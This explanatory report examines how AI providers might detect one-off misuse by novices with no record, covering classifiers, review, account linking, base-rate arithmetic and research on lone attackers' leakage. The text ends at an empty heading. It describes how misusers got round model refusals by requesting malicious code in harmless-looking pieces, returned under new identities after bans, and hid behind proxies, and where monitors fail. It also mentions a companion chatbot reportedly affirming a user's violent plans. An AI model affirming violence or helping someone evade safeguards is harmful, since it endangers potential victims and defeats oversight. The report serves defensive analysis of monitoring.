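# Detecting one-off misuse of AI models by novices with no history of misuse

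## What one-off misuse is and why monitoring finds it hard

One-off misuse of an AI model is harmful use by someone with no earlier misuse known to the provider, the company that runs the model. One example is a teenager who has never broken the provider's rules and asks a chatbot to help plan an attack on a school. Another is an office worker who gets a model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the largest providers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), publish regular reports on the misuse they catch, but these mostly cover groups and persistent operators. Their persistence is a large part of how the companies found them.

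The hardest version of the problem involves a novice, a person without the training or experience that the harmful act would normally need. Being a novice is separate from misusing a model only once, since a trained chemist can misuse a model once and a novice can misuse one daily for a year. The combination is worrying because a model's help matters most to someone who could not otherwise carry out the harmful act, and because such a person is unlikely to be on a list of known hackers or extremists. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hacking operations and individuals, and that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack.

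What the newcomer lacks is a pattern history: earlier flags, linked accounts, known infrastructure or repeated behaviour that lets a provider recognise an actor. (A flag is an automatic mark on a message, conversation or account that sends it for blocking or review. Infrastructure here means things like servers, internet addresses and email accounts.)

A person with no history with a provider may still have a history elsewhere, or may have used the provider before under another account. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Other people are new to the provider but have a record with the police, a school, an employer, or another AI company. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation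 exposed by Anthropic that turned out to belong to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. Sharing could in principle give the provider records held elsewhere, with some loss of privacy. But some people have no record with anyone, which leaves the provider with very little to go on besides the conversation.

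### How providers monitor

Monitoring starts with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or behaviour into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page last updated in May 2026, also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Hash-matching and blocklists find only what somebody has already catalogued, so classifiers and reasoning models have to catch new requests written in a user's own words. Both make mistakes, and OpenAI has written that when its filters let through content they should have blocked, the classifier has usually underestimated how severe the content was.

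According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They then dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for a deeper investigation. The company says it looks beyond the single message because some risks become clear only across a long conversation, or across several. In an update the following month, OpenAI called this work a difficult, long-term challenge because the signs can be subtle, scattered over many messages or buried in ordinary talk. The work covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might later explore extending it to biology and hacking.

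Linking accounts is a separate job, and much of it has little to do with what any one message contains. Investigators compare email addresses, network traffic, hours of activity and tasks that recur across accounts. They also have tools for finding patterns of misuse across large volumes of conversations. Anthropic (2025) credited two of these tools, Clio and hierarchical summarization, along with its classifiers, for the cases it reported that March. Clio groups conversations by subject, while hierarchical summarization summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries.

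The last stage is human investigation, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes. Leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They then ban the accounts, feed what they learned back into the classifiers, and share it with governments and other companies when they think it is relevant.

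A classifier can flag a newcomer's first message as easily as anyone's thousandth, and a reviewer can read a first conversation, but linking needs at least two things to link. OpenAI also considers a user's history when deciding how to respond to a confirmed violation, listing "past or repeat violations" among the factors it weighs. Newer measures also rely on repeated behavior. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after multiple chats in which the user seems to fixate on violence.

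### How far the published cases depend on repetition

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the threat activity it saw fell into what it called a gray zone. Requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website, for example, could be innocent or abusive depending on context. To avoid disrupting ordinary users, the company focused on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

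The cases in that report show such patterns. A Russian-speaking malware developer was refused when asking for malicious code outright, and so asked for pieces, such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser. OpenAI noted that these pieces were not inherently malicious. The developer's use of several accounts, work on the same code across many conversations, and posts about the activity in a Telegram channel for criminal groups revealed the misuse. In another case, a set of Korean-language accounts each stuck to a narrow and fairly dull technical task, such as converting browser extensions from Chrome to Safari. Many of the accounts were active during the same short periods, and their activity overlapped with a security firm's description of attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. In a Chinese-language case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that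 had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. A person who sent any one of these prompts once, from an email address with no history of abuse, would have looked like a programmer.

OpenAI's other reports are similar. Early in 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that connecting accounts and behaviour had revealed links between activities that had seemed unrelated. In June, OpenAI (2025) reported that some accounts used infrastructure related to two hacking groups that others had already attributed to China. Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involve clusters of accounts, and the report stresses studying how actors behave as well as what they write. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and expanded to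 cover a fake think tank and everything built around it.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 has perhaps the clearest example of misuse that is hard to see in a single conversation. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the romantic partners, and in two weeks over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible in any single conversation, so monitoring each conversation more closely would not have helped much. The same report describes a Russian procurement manager who evaded export controls through price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each of them mundane on its own. Another account had drafted a grant application for research on poxviruses. Investigators traced its logins to proxies (relay servers that hide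 a user's location) shared with a batch of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

A single flag can still be enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, one blocked request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible set off one of Anthropic's larger biological investigations. But the application also pointed to a military research institute, and the investigators found a whole platform behind it. A novice's question would not give investigators an institution to look into.

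Novices may, however, be worse at hiding their intent. Anthropic observed that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since sophisticated ones make their requests look beneficial. OpenAI's February 2026 report mentions scam workers who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". If beginners tend to state what they want, the content of a single conversation is more useful for detecting them than for detecting a spy service. The threat reports cannot establish how much more useful, because of how the companies select cases. Anthropic called its cases the most notable and novel it had found and said they were not typical misuse. Such a report would rarely include a lone user whom a classifier catches and a reviewer bans on the first evening. OpenAI has also written that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the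 company and the user.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If a provider has only content to go on, how well it can detect misuse depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property being tested for. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A reviewer or a police officer wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real.

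Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds, the ratio of real cases to harmless ones. Call anything observable that is more common among people who go on to do harm than among others a signal. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in real cases than in harmless ones, and for a flag this is simply the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Then:

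Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

In this hypothetical example, a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Human reviewers read everything the classifier flags and keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

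| | Planning violence | Harmless | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | about 89 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 113 |

Although the classifier in this example is excellent and the reviewers dismiss 99 of every 100 false alarms, fewer than 1% of the people still flagged after review are planning misuse. The classifier has a likelihood ratio of 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001) and the review has one of 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01), which multiply to 89,100. The prior odds are about 1 to 10 million, so for a flagged person to be as likely as not to be a real planner, the combined ratio would have to be about 10 million, or about 112 times the ratio in this example. To reach even odds without review, a classifier with the same sensitivity could make only about 100 false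 flags among a billion people.

This difficulty has long been known in polygraph tests of employees and in medicine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the medical example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The planners in the example are a thousand times rarer than people with that disease.

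Multiplying the two likelihood ratios also overstates how much the reviewers help, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They would not be, since both judge the same words. A novelist's realistic murder plot that trips the classifier is the sort of text that worries a human reader too. If the reviewers' 1% error rate came from a trial on ordinary conversations, their rate on the flagged ones, which include many hard cases, might be 10%. About 100,000 harmless people would then remain instead of 10,000, and the positive predictive value would drop below 0.1%. Dependence can help reviewers keep slightly more of the real planners, because those the classifier caught are probably the most explicit and so the easiest to confirm. But the reviewers were already keeping 90% of them, so that share could rise by at most 10 percentage points.

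There is little reason to expect reviewers to be as good as the example assumes. When clinicians working with OpenAI rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a stranger means to kill someone is a different task, but probably at least as hard. At five minutes each, a million flags would also take roughly 83,000 hours to review, which is more than 45 people working full time for a year. If a million flags arrived every week, the job would need about 2,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read.

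The example also makes detection look easier than it is. It assumes that every planner discusses the plan with the chatbot, but some will use it only for unrelated tasks such as homework. Its false-positive rate is per user, while many classifiers score each message. To keep the chance of a false flag at 0.1% for a harmless user who sends 100 messages, a classifier with independent errors must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 100,000.

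The assumed number of planners, 100 among a billion users, could easily be too low, which would make the conclusion too pessimistic. Nobody outside the companies can check it. OpenAI made over 200 referrals (reports about users that a company makes to the police on its own initiative) in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no number of users or conversations behind them, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If there were 10,000 planners instead, the same classifier and reviewers would end with about 8,900 true flags and 10,000 false ones, close to even odds. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a number that is very hard to estimate. More serious acts are also rarer, so a smaller share of the flags for them would be correct.

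Even odds is a somewhat arbitrary bar, because the right bar depends on what the provider does with a flag. Showing someone the number of a crisis line does almost no harm, so a provider could reasonably do it at odds of 1 to 10,000. Sending the police to someone's home calls for a higher bar. Yet a person who thinks preventing one massacre is worth 112 mistaken visits would send them even at the odds the example ends with, provided the visits prevent the attacks. Much of the disagreement about monitoring is about how many mistaken interventions are acceptable to prevent one attack, and better classifiers would change the odds without resolving that disagreement.

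The formula also shows how much a known pattern of misuse helps investigators. Suppose half of a criminal group's accounts connect through one particular proxy, and only one in 100,000 other accounts does. Connecting through that proxy then has a likelihood ratio of 50,000, which is more than the classifier and extensive reading could provide. Because this evidence comes from outside the text, it is also much closer to being independent of them. Investigators can also start from a better prior by searching where misuse is already likely. When Anthropic swept 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but people could read through the whole list in an afternoon. A one-off misuser has no known pattern or affiliation to narrow the search, so investigators have to look in the rest of the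 traffic, which is far too large to read.

### How common alarming conversations are

Estimates OpenAI published in October 2025 give some idea of how many harmless people say things that would worry a reader. In a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. The shares of messages are smaller, with 0.05% containing explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

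Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to the more than 800 million weekly users at the time and estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly.

None of these figures measures intent to harm others, and OpenAI's post gave no estimate for that. Someone who is thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality is not necessarily planning to hurt anyone else. The figures matter here because a violence classifier has to work among these users. The share of users who explicitly discuss ending their lives in a given week is larger than 0.1%, which sounds like a strict false-positive rate. If a violence classifier wrongly flagged one in ten of those 1.2 million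 people, that group alone would produce 120,000 false flags in a week.

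## What lone attackers did before they attacked

A provider that sees only a conversation has to rely on the user saying something revealing in it. Research on lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction from a group, gives some idea of how often they reveal themselves. Researchers call it leakage when an attacker tells someone else, directly or indirectly, that they intend to attack. Most of the attackers studied acted before chatbots were common, so they told relatives, friends or strangers, or posted on websites.

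### How many attackers told someone

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. This FBI study drew almost entirely on police case files. The researchers started with a list of 160 shootings and kept those with detailed enough files, leaving out any that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. The cases they kept had more deaths on average than those they excluded.

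Thirty-five of the 63 shooters (56%) had leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight shooters under 18 and about half of the adults. Some leaks were vague. One shooter, for example, talked to a gas station clerk about killing "a family". There was often time to notice. The FBI could establish how long 34 of the shooters had planned, and 26 of them had planned for a week or longer.

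The researchers also counted concerning behaviours, meaning those that had made someone uneasy about the safety or well-being of people around the shooter. Shooters showed an average of 4.7, and all but three showed at least two. The category is broad, covering threats and physical aggression but also poor work performance, weight changes and bad sleep. Silver and colleagues accept that many of these behaviours would not have suggested deadly violence to a reasonable person at the time.

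People noticed concerning behaviour in what the shooter said aloud in 95% of cases, in something the shooter wrote in 27%, and online in 16%. Partners, schoolmates and relatives noticed most often. In 54% of cases, at least one person who noticed did nothing. Someone reported concerning behaviour to the police in 41% of cases, but according to the study, no bystander reported a leak to them.

The FBI then reviewed 52 terrorist attacks by lone offenders that took place in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* page. In a quarter of the cases, someone else knew of the attacker's research, planning or preparation, according to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*. Bystanders had worried about the attacker's behaviour in every case, and 96% of the attackers had produced writings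 or videos.

Academic researchers found more leakage. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and concluded that other people generally knew about the grievance, the extremist views or the intent to use violence. According to *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021), that study found that others knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79% of cases, and that family or friends knew of a specific intent to engage in terrorism in 64%. Rose and Morrison also cite a later study by Meloy and Gill, which found leakage in 85% of 111 lone actors. RUSI (2016), a London defence think tank, reported the lowest figure for leakage as such, at 46% of the lone-actor terrorists it studied.

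Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counted.

| Source | What it counted | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI terrorism study | Someone else knew of research, planning or preparation | 25% of 52 |
| RUSI | Leakage, intentional or unwitting | 46% |
| Silver and colleagues | Any clue to violent intent that reached a third party | 56% of 63 |
| Gill and colleagues | Others knew specifics of the preparation | 58% of 119 |
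| Gill and colleagues | Family or friends knew of the specific intent | 64% of 119 |
| Meloy and Gill | Leakage as a warning behaviour | 85% of 111 |

The 25% and the 58% measure nearly the same thing, so definitions don't fully explain the gap. Another likely reason is that Gill and colleagues included people who planned an attack but never carried it out, while the FBI's terrorists had all attacked. Someone who tells others about a plot is more likely to end up in court before the attack, which raises the leakage rate in any sample that includes foiled plots. A provider hoping to catch attackers whom nobody else would stop should therefore expect a leakage rate closer to the lower figures.

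Criminal records were common but far from universal. In the 2018 study, 35% of the adults had a conviction, few of them for violence. In the terrorism study, 70% had at least one arrest as an adult, according to the homeland security news site HSToday, though most had no earlier arrest for a violent offence. *Background and Preparatory Behaviours of Right-Wing Extremist Lone Actors* (Bouhana, Corner and colleagues, 2018), which used an expanded version of the "Bombing Alone" data, found convictions among about 49% of 125 people. The US Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), covering 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020, found that most attackers had worried people around them and that nearly two-thirds had a criminal history. A check of police records would have found nothing on roughly 30% to 65% of these attackers, depending on the study and on whether arrests count.

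### What they said, and to whom

The audience for a leak varied with the attacker's ideology. RUSI found that 45% of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. Right-wing attackers more often leaked on the internet, which accounted for 41% of their leakage.

Rose and Morrison sorted leaks by content, using court records on 31 people in the United States who were inspired but not commanded by the Islamic State (ISIS) and who planned, carried out or helped with an attack between 2014 and 2019. They distinguished leaks of support (praise for ISIS or for earlier attackers), intent (a wish to commit violence) and specifics (details of research, plans and preparations). Attackers mostly expressed support to members of the public, in writing and online. They more often revealed intent and specifics to people they took for fellow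 sympathisers, usually aloud.

The leaks that most often appeared in writing were also the least informative, which is discouraging for anyone who scans text. Praise for a terrorist group is much more common than a plan to attack on its behalf. But the sample is small, and some of the supposed sympathisers were undercover FBI agents whose job was to get the suspect to talk. Rose and Morrison found a significant relationship between leakage and contact with the FBI, so the court records they used may contain more spoken detail than attackers would have volunteered to anyone else.

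### Warning behaviours and the TRAP-18

Threat assessors, the police officers and psychologists who judge whether a particular person is dangerous, treat leakage as one of eight warning behaviours. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes these as patterns of change that may be evidence of accelerating risk. The first two columns below summarise the paper's definitions. The third is an inference from those definitions about what a provider might see in a single conversation.

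| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Visible in one conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or starting an attack | Yes, if the user asks for help with it |
| Fixation | A growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate | The preoccupation perhaps, the deterioration rarely |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause or as akin to earlier attackers | Yes |
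| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, often to test one's own capacity for it | Only if the user mentions it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, usually in the last hours, days or weeks | Hardly ever |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | Yes, if a chatbot counts as a third party |
| Last resort | Desperation, with a sense that violence is necessary and time is short | Yes |
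| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police | Only if the user drafts the threat there |

Fixation and energy bursts are changes in a person's behaviour, so a provider can hardly recognise them in a new user. Spouses and teachers know how the person behaved before, which may be why they noticed so much in the FBI's cases.

The eight warning behaviours are the first part of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), a checklist by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. The other ten items are slower-moving "distal characteristics". They include a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that justifies acting, rejection by an extremist group, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career, mental disorder and a history of criminal violence. An assessor marks each item as present or absent. The checklist has no cutoff score. As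 a working rule, a single warning behaviour calls for active management, such as interviewing the person and checking records, while distal characteristics alone call for monitoring.

Assessors apply that rule to people someone has already reported. If a provider applied it to all its users, a single ambiguous remark would open a case, and there would be too many cases to manage.

Meloy and Gill found at least half of the checklist's 18 indicators in 70% of their 111 lone actors. This is weak evidence that the checklist works, because researchers developed it by studying terrorists and it should therefore fit them. Comparisons between attackers and other worrying people are more useful, and Guldimann and Meloy describe two. In the first, Challacombe and Lucas scored 58 American "sovereign citizens", extremists who reject the government's authority. Of these, 30 had committed violent or dangerous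 acts and 28 had committed nonviolent crimes. The total score put 75.9% of them in the correct group, compared with 52% for guessing "violent" every time.

The second study compared 33 North American terrorist attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had investigated and managed, and who did not attack. Pathway behaviour, identification, energy bursts and last-resort behaviour were more common among the attackers, and direct threats were less common. Leakage did not distinguish the two groups, nor did it distinguish school shooters from other students of concern in an earlier comparison that Rose and Morrison cite. It did distinguish the violent sovereign citizens from the nonviolent ones, so the evidence on leakage is mixed.

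A plausible explanation is that people often come to an assessor's attention because they leaked, so both groups contain many leakers. Leakage would then help assessors find people to look at but do little to show which of them are dangerous. Similarly, if an AI company's classifier selects users because they stated a violent intent, that statement can't help a reviewer tell them apart, and the reviewer has to look for something else in the conversation, such as a plan.

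All these studies are small and retrospective, and Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge that developers who test their own instrument tend to be biased towards it. They also point out that an assessor who intervenes usually doesn't find out whether the person would have attacked. Some of the 23 people in the second study might have attacked if nobody had intervened.

### The same signs in people who never attack

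Most of the research described so far has no comparison group of ordinary people, so it doesn't show how often people who never hurt anyone say similar things. Silver and colleagues warn that, with a couple of exceptions, they made no comparison with the general population, and that their findings have no predictive value for individuals.

Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) set out to measure that in *The Base Rate Study*. They turned a codebook for lone-actor terrorists into a questionnaire and gave it to 2,108 adults aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They recruited these adults through a website that pays people to take part in research.

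The researchers expected people to be shy about some of the questions, so they tested an indirect method on part of the sample. Participants saw a list of statements and gave only the number that applied to them. One group's list had an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages should equal the share of people to whom that statement applies. The method failed, implying that −40% of people had interacted with extremists online. So for the sensitive items, the researchers used the answers of the 706 people they had asked directly.

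Of those 706, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. About one in five had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 10.9% had interacted with extremists online, and 7.1% had searched for extremist material. In the full sample, 22.6% knew of someone else's extremist ideology, and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The sample was not representative, but even if 7.8% were several times too high, a country where everyone reported such threats would receive far more reports than it has terrorists.

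Many supposed risk factors, including financial problems, troubled relationships and a recent death in the family, were more common among ordinary people than among the terrorists. Part of the difference comes from how the data were collected. Survey participants could report experiences as minor as a broken promise, while the terrorists' data came from court papers and news reports, which rarely mention such things. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat hardship as a warning sign.

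We can calculate rough likelihood ratios for five signs by combining the survey with the figures of Bouhana and colleagues, who appear to describe the same 125 terrorists.

| Sign | Lone-actor terrorists | Survey | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous criminal conviction | 49% | 2.6% | about 19 |
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 64% | 12.8% | about 5 |
| Substance abuse | 26% | 9.5% | about 3 |
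| Diagnosed mental disorder | 41% | 26.2% | about 1.6 |
| Read about other lone attackers | 26% | 18.7% | about 1.4 |

An expressed desire to hurt others is the closest thing in the table to what a chatbot provider might see, but its ratio is only 5. If one user in 10 million is planning serious violence, as in the earlier example, the share among users who have expressed a desire to hurt others is about one in 2 million.

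The ratio is also uncertain for reasons other than sample size. Reporters and police search an attacker's past for violent remarks, and survey participants may not admit to theirs, so the real ratio could be lower than 5. But coders working from public records count an unreported remark as absent, so the real ratio could also be higher. The terrorists were 97.6% male and the survey sample 45% male, so some of the difference may be between men and women. The survey item also covers everything from a flash of temper to a considered wish to kill, so a detailed statement in a chat could be far stronger evidence than this average suggests.

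The strongest sign in the table is a criminal conviction, but the provider normally cannot see convictions, and a newcomer to crime has none. About 51% of the terrorists had no conviction, against 97% of the survey participants, so learning that a person has none only roughly halves the odds that they are a terrorist. Clemmow and colleagues found no reliable difference between terrorists and the public in how often they engaged with lone attackers' manifestos or with material about such attackers, so asking a chatbot about a past massacre is very weak evidence by itself.

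Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts violent extremism, and that combinations of factors matter more. On average, the terrorists showed 2.7 of the more sensitive signs of exposure to extremism, such as contact with extremists, while the survey participants showed 0.7. But combinations are the evidence a provider is least likely to have about someone who makes only one request.

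### An attacker without a clear ideology

Several of these studies selected people for their ideology, as do some prevention programmes, and this can exclude dangerous people. Fewer than 7% of the shooters in the 2018 FBI study had ideology or hatred of a group as their main grievance, and most had personal grudges. HSToday reported that even among the lone terrorists the FBI studied, 19% had motives classed as "other" or idiosyncratic, and three-quarters supported more than one violent ideology or one that mixed several themes.

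On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Between 2019 and 2021 he was referred three times to Prevent, the British government programme that tries to divert people from terrorism. The first referral came after he looked up school shootings in class. Officers closed the case each time. The government's *Prevent Learning Review* (2025) found that they closed it too early and gave too much weight to the absence of a distinct ideology.

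Rudakubana did have a history, and several public bodies held parts of it. A public inquiry under the retired judge Adrian Fulford heard that in March 2022, more than two years before the murders, Rudakubana's mother reported him missing and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he wanted to stab someone, the inquiry heard. If he had signed up with an AI company as a new user, it would have known none of this. At most, it would have seen a teenager with a morbid interest in violence who supported no cause that a list of extremist groups or slogans could match.

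If a programme or classifier didn't require an ideology, it could cover people like him. It would also cover many more harmless teenagers, since an interest in violence is much more common than commitment to a terrorist cause. As with flags, whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on whether those teenagers are offered help or investigated by the police.

### Whether telling a chatbot counts as leakage

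A leak, as usually defined, requires a third party to receive it, and a chatbot may not count as one. In practice, it matters whether words typed to a chatbot are evidence of danger in the way that words spoken to a friend are.

Intent expressed to a chatbot arguably counts as leakage, partly because it is recorded in writing, whoever the audience was. The FBI's definition already comes close to covering this. It includes unintentional leaks and lists journals, artwork and school assignments among the places where leakage can appear. A chat log is at least as revealing as a journal, and the provider can read it before an attack instead of afterwards.

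Chatbots may also make planning more visible. Silver and colleagues often could not establish when a shooter had begun planning, because so much of it took place in the shooter's head. Someone who works through the details of an attack with a chatbot leaves a record of that thinking, and the request would count as pathway behaviour even if the user never said they intended to attack.

In *Early Detection of Lone-Wolf Radicalization*, Beşgül (2026) argues that chatbots could serve as an early-warning system. The paper starts from the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II and was arrested there. Chail had formed an intimate relationship with a chatbot on Replika, a companion app, and prosecutors argued that the chatbot had affirmed his violent plans. Beşgül proposes that the system monitor users' emotional cues, track how their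 stories about themselves change, and pass worrying cases on with an explanation.

The Chail case is good evidence that attackers sometimes tell a chatbot what they plan to do. It doesn't show how many other Replika users wrote similar things and never attacked anyone. Beşgül's study is conceptual and does not test the signals it proposes. Some of them look very weak, such as the phrase "I don't matter", which many lonely or depressed people might type. Tracking a change from grievance to ideology to readiness seems more promising, but it requires repeated conversations, so it would help least with a user who appears once.

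There are also good reasons to doubt that the research on leakage applies to chatbots. People often treat conversations with a chatbot as private. Someone who tells a friend about a planned shooting may want attention or approval, or may want to be talked out of it, and accepts some risk that the friend will tell others. Typing the same words to a chatbot takes less commitment, so more people are likely to do it without meaning it. Some may be venting about an ex-partner or testing what the chatbot will say. Others are writing fiction or playing a role, and what they write can be as detailed as a real plan. In a survey, 12.8% of adults admitted to having expressed a desire to hurt others, and the share who have ever typed something similar to a chatbot could well be higher.

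A friend can also judge tone, and knows whether the speaker owns a gun or has just lost a job, while a provider's reviewer has only the text. Some people may confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, in which case the warning would go to a company that does not know them. The studies of earlier attackers cannot show how often this happens, and neither can a single case such as that of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned before the shooting.

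A likelihood ratio for statements made to chatbots would help, but no one has produced one, and doing so would require the chat logs of attackers and of a large sample of ordinary users. The nearest guide is research on statements made elsewhere. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* compared 21 European jihadists whose crimes were related to homicide with other jihadist offenders. In the homicide group, 67% had expressed an intention to commit their terrorist act, against 40% of the others, a ratio of 1.7. For having identified a target, the figures were 86% and 37%, a ratio of 2.3. These ratios are low partly because everyone in the comparison was already a terrorist offender, but they suggest that a reviewer should take a named target more seriously than a declaration of intent.

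It is unclear whether attackers would type such details to an AI model, since the people in Rose and Morrison's cases mostly reserved them for conversations with supposed allies. But attackers may see a companion chatbot that agrees with everything as an ally, in which case they could tell it more of the specifics than they would post on a public forum.

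## Screening employees who have no record

Intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and large companies have spent decades looking for insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, among staff with clean records. An employee who passes a background check and later starts selling secrets has nothing on file, much like someone who misuses a chatbot once. Employers also screen whole groups of staff, so their results include honest people, whom most studies of lone attackers leave out.

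### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of the polygraph's accuracy for *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Nearly all the studies were about specific incidents, such as mock crimes, and the council concluded that in such cases the polygraph does much better than chance but is far from perfect. Screening is harder because there is no particular event to ask about. The examiner has to ask broad questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and honest people differ over what counts as doing so.

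The National Research Council calculated the results of screening a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The council thought real polygraph screening was very unlikely to reach 0.90. The last two columns below are calculated from the council's counts using the formulas for rare events given earlier.

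| Threshold set to catch | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flagged who are spies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 50% of spies | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 15 |
| 20% of spies | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% | 51 |

The counts add up. Recalculating the false alarms from the simple bell-curve model that the council describes gives about 1,660, 350 and 40, which is close enough to these counts. The accompanying text has one error. It gives 9,959 as the number of correct results at the strictest setting, but that is the number of people who pass, including eight spies. The number of correct results is 9,953.

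All three rows describe the same test. Each person gets a score, and liars tend to score higher, but some honest people are nervous and some liars are calm, so the scores overlap. Whoever runs the programme chooses the cutoff above which a person fails. Lowering this cutoff catches more spies but also fails more honest people. Only a more accurate test can catch more spies and fail fewer honest people at the same time.

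Catching more spies also means flagging more loyal employees for each extra spy caught. Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one catches three more spies and flags 301 more loyal employees, or about 100 per spy. Moving from the middle setting to the most suspicious one catches another three and flags 1,258 more, or about 420 per spy.

Overall accuracy is a very poor way to choose a setting. At the strictest setting, the test classifies 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

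Experience with criminal suspects is also a misleading guide to screening employees. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the same test set to catch 80% of the guilty flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 (83%) are guilty. A detective could reasonably find the polygraph useful and still be wrong to recommend it for screening laboratory employees.

### How agencies used the polygraph

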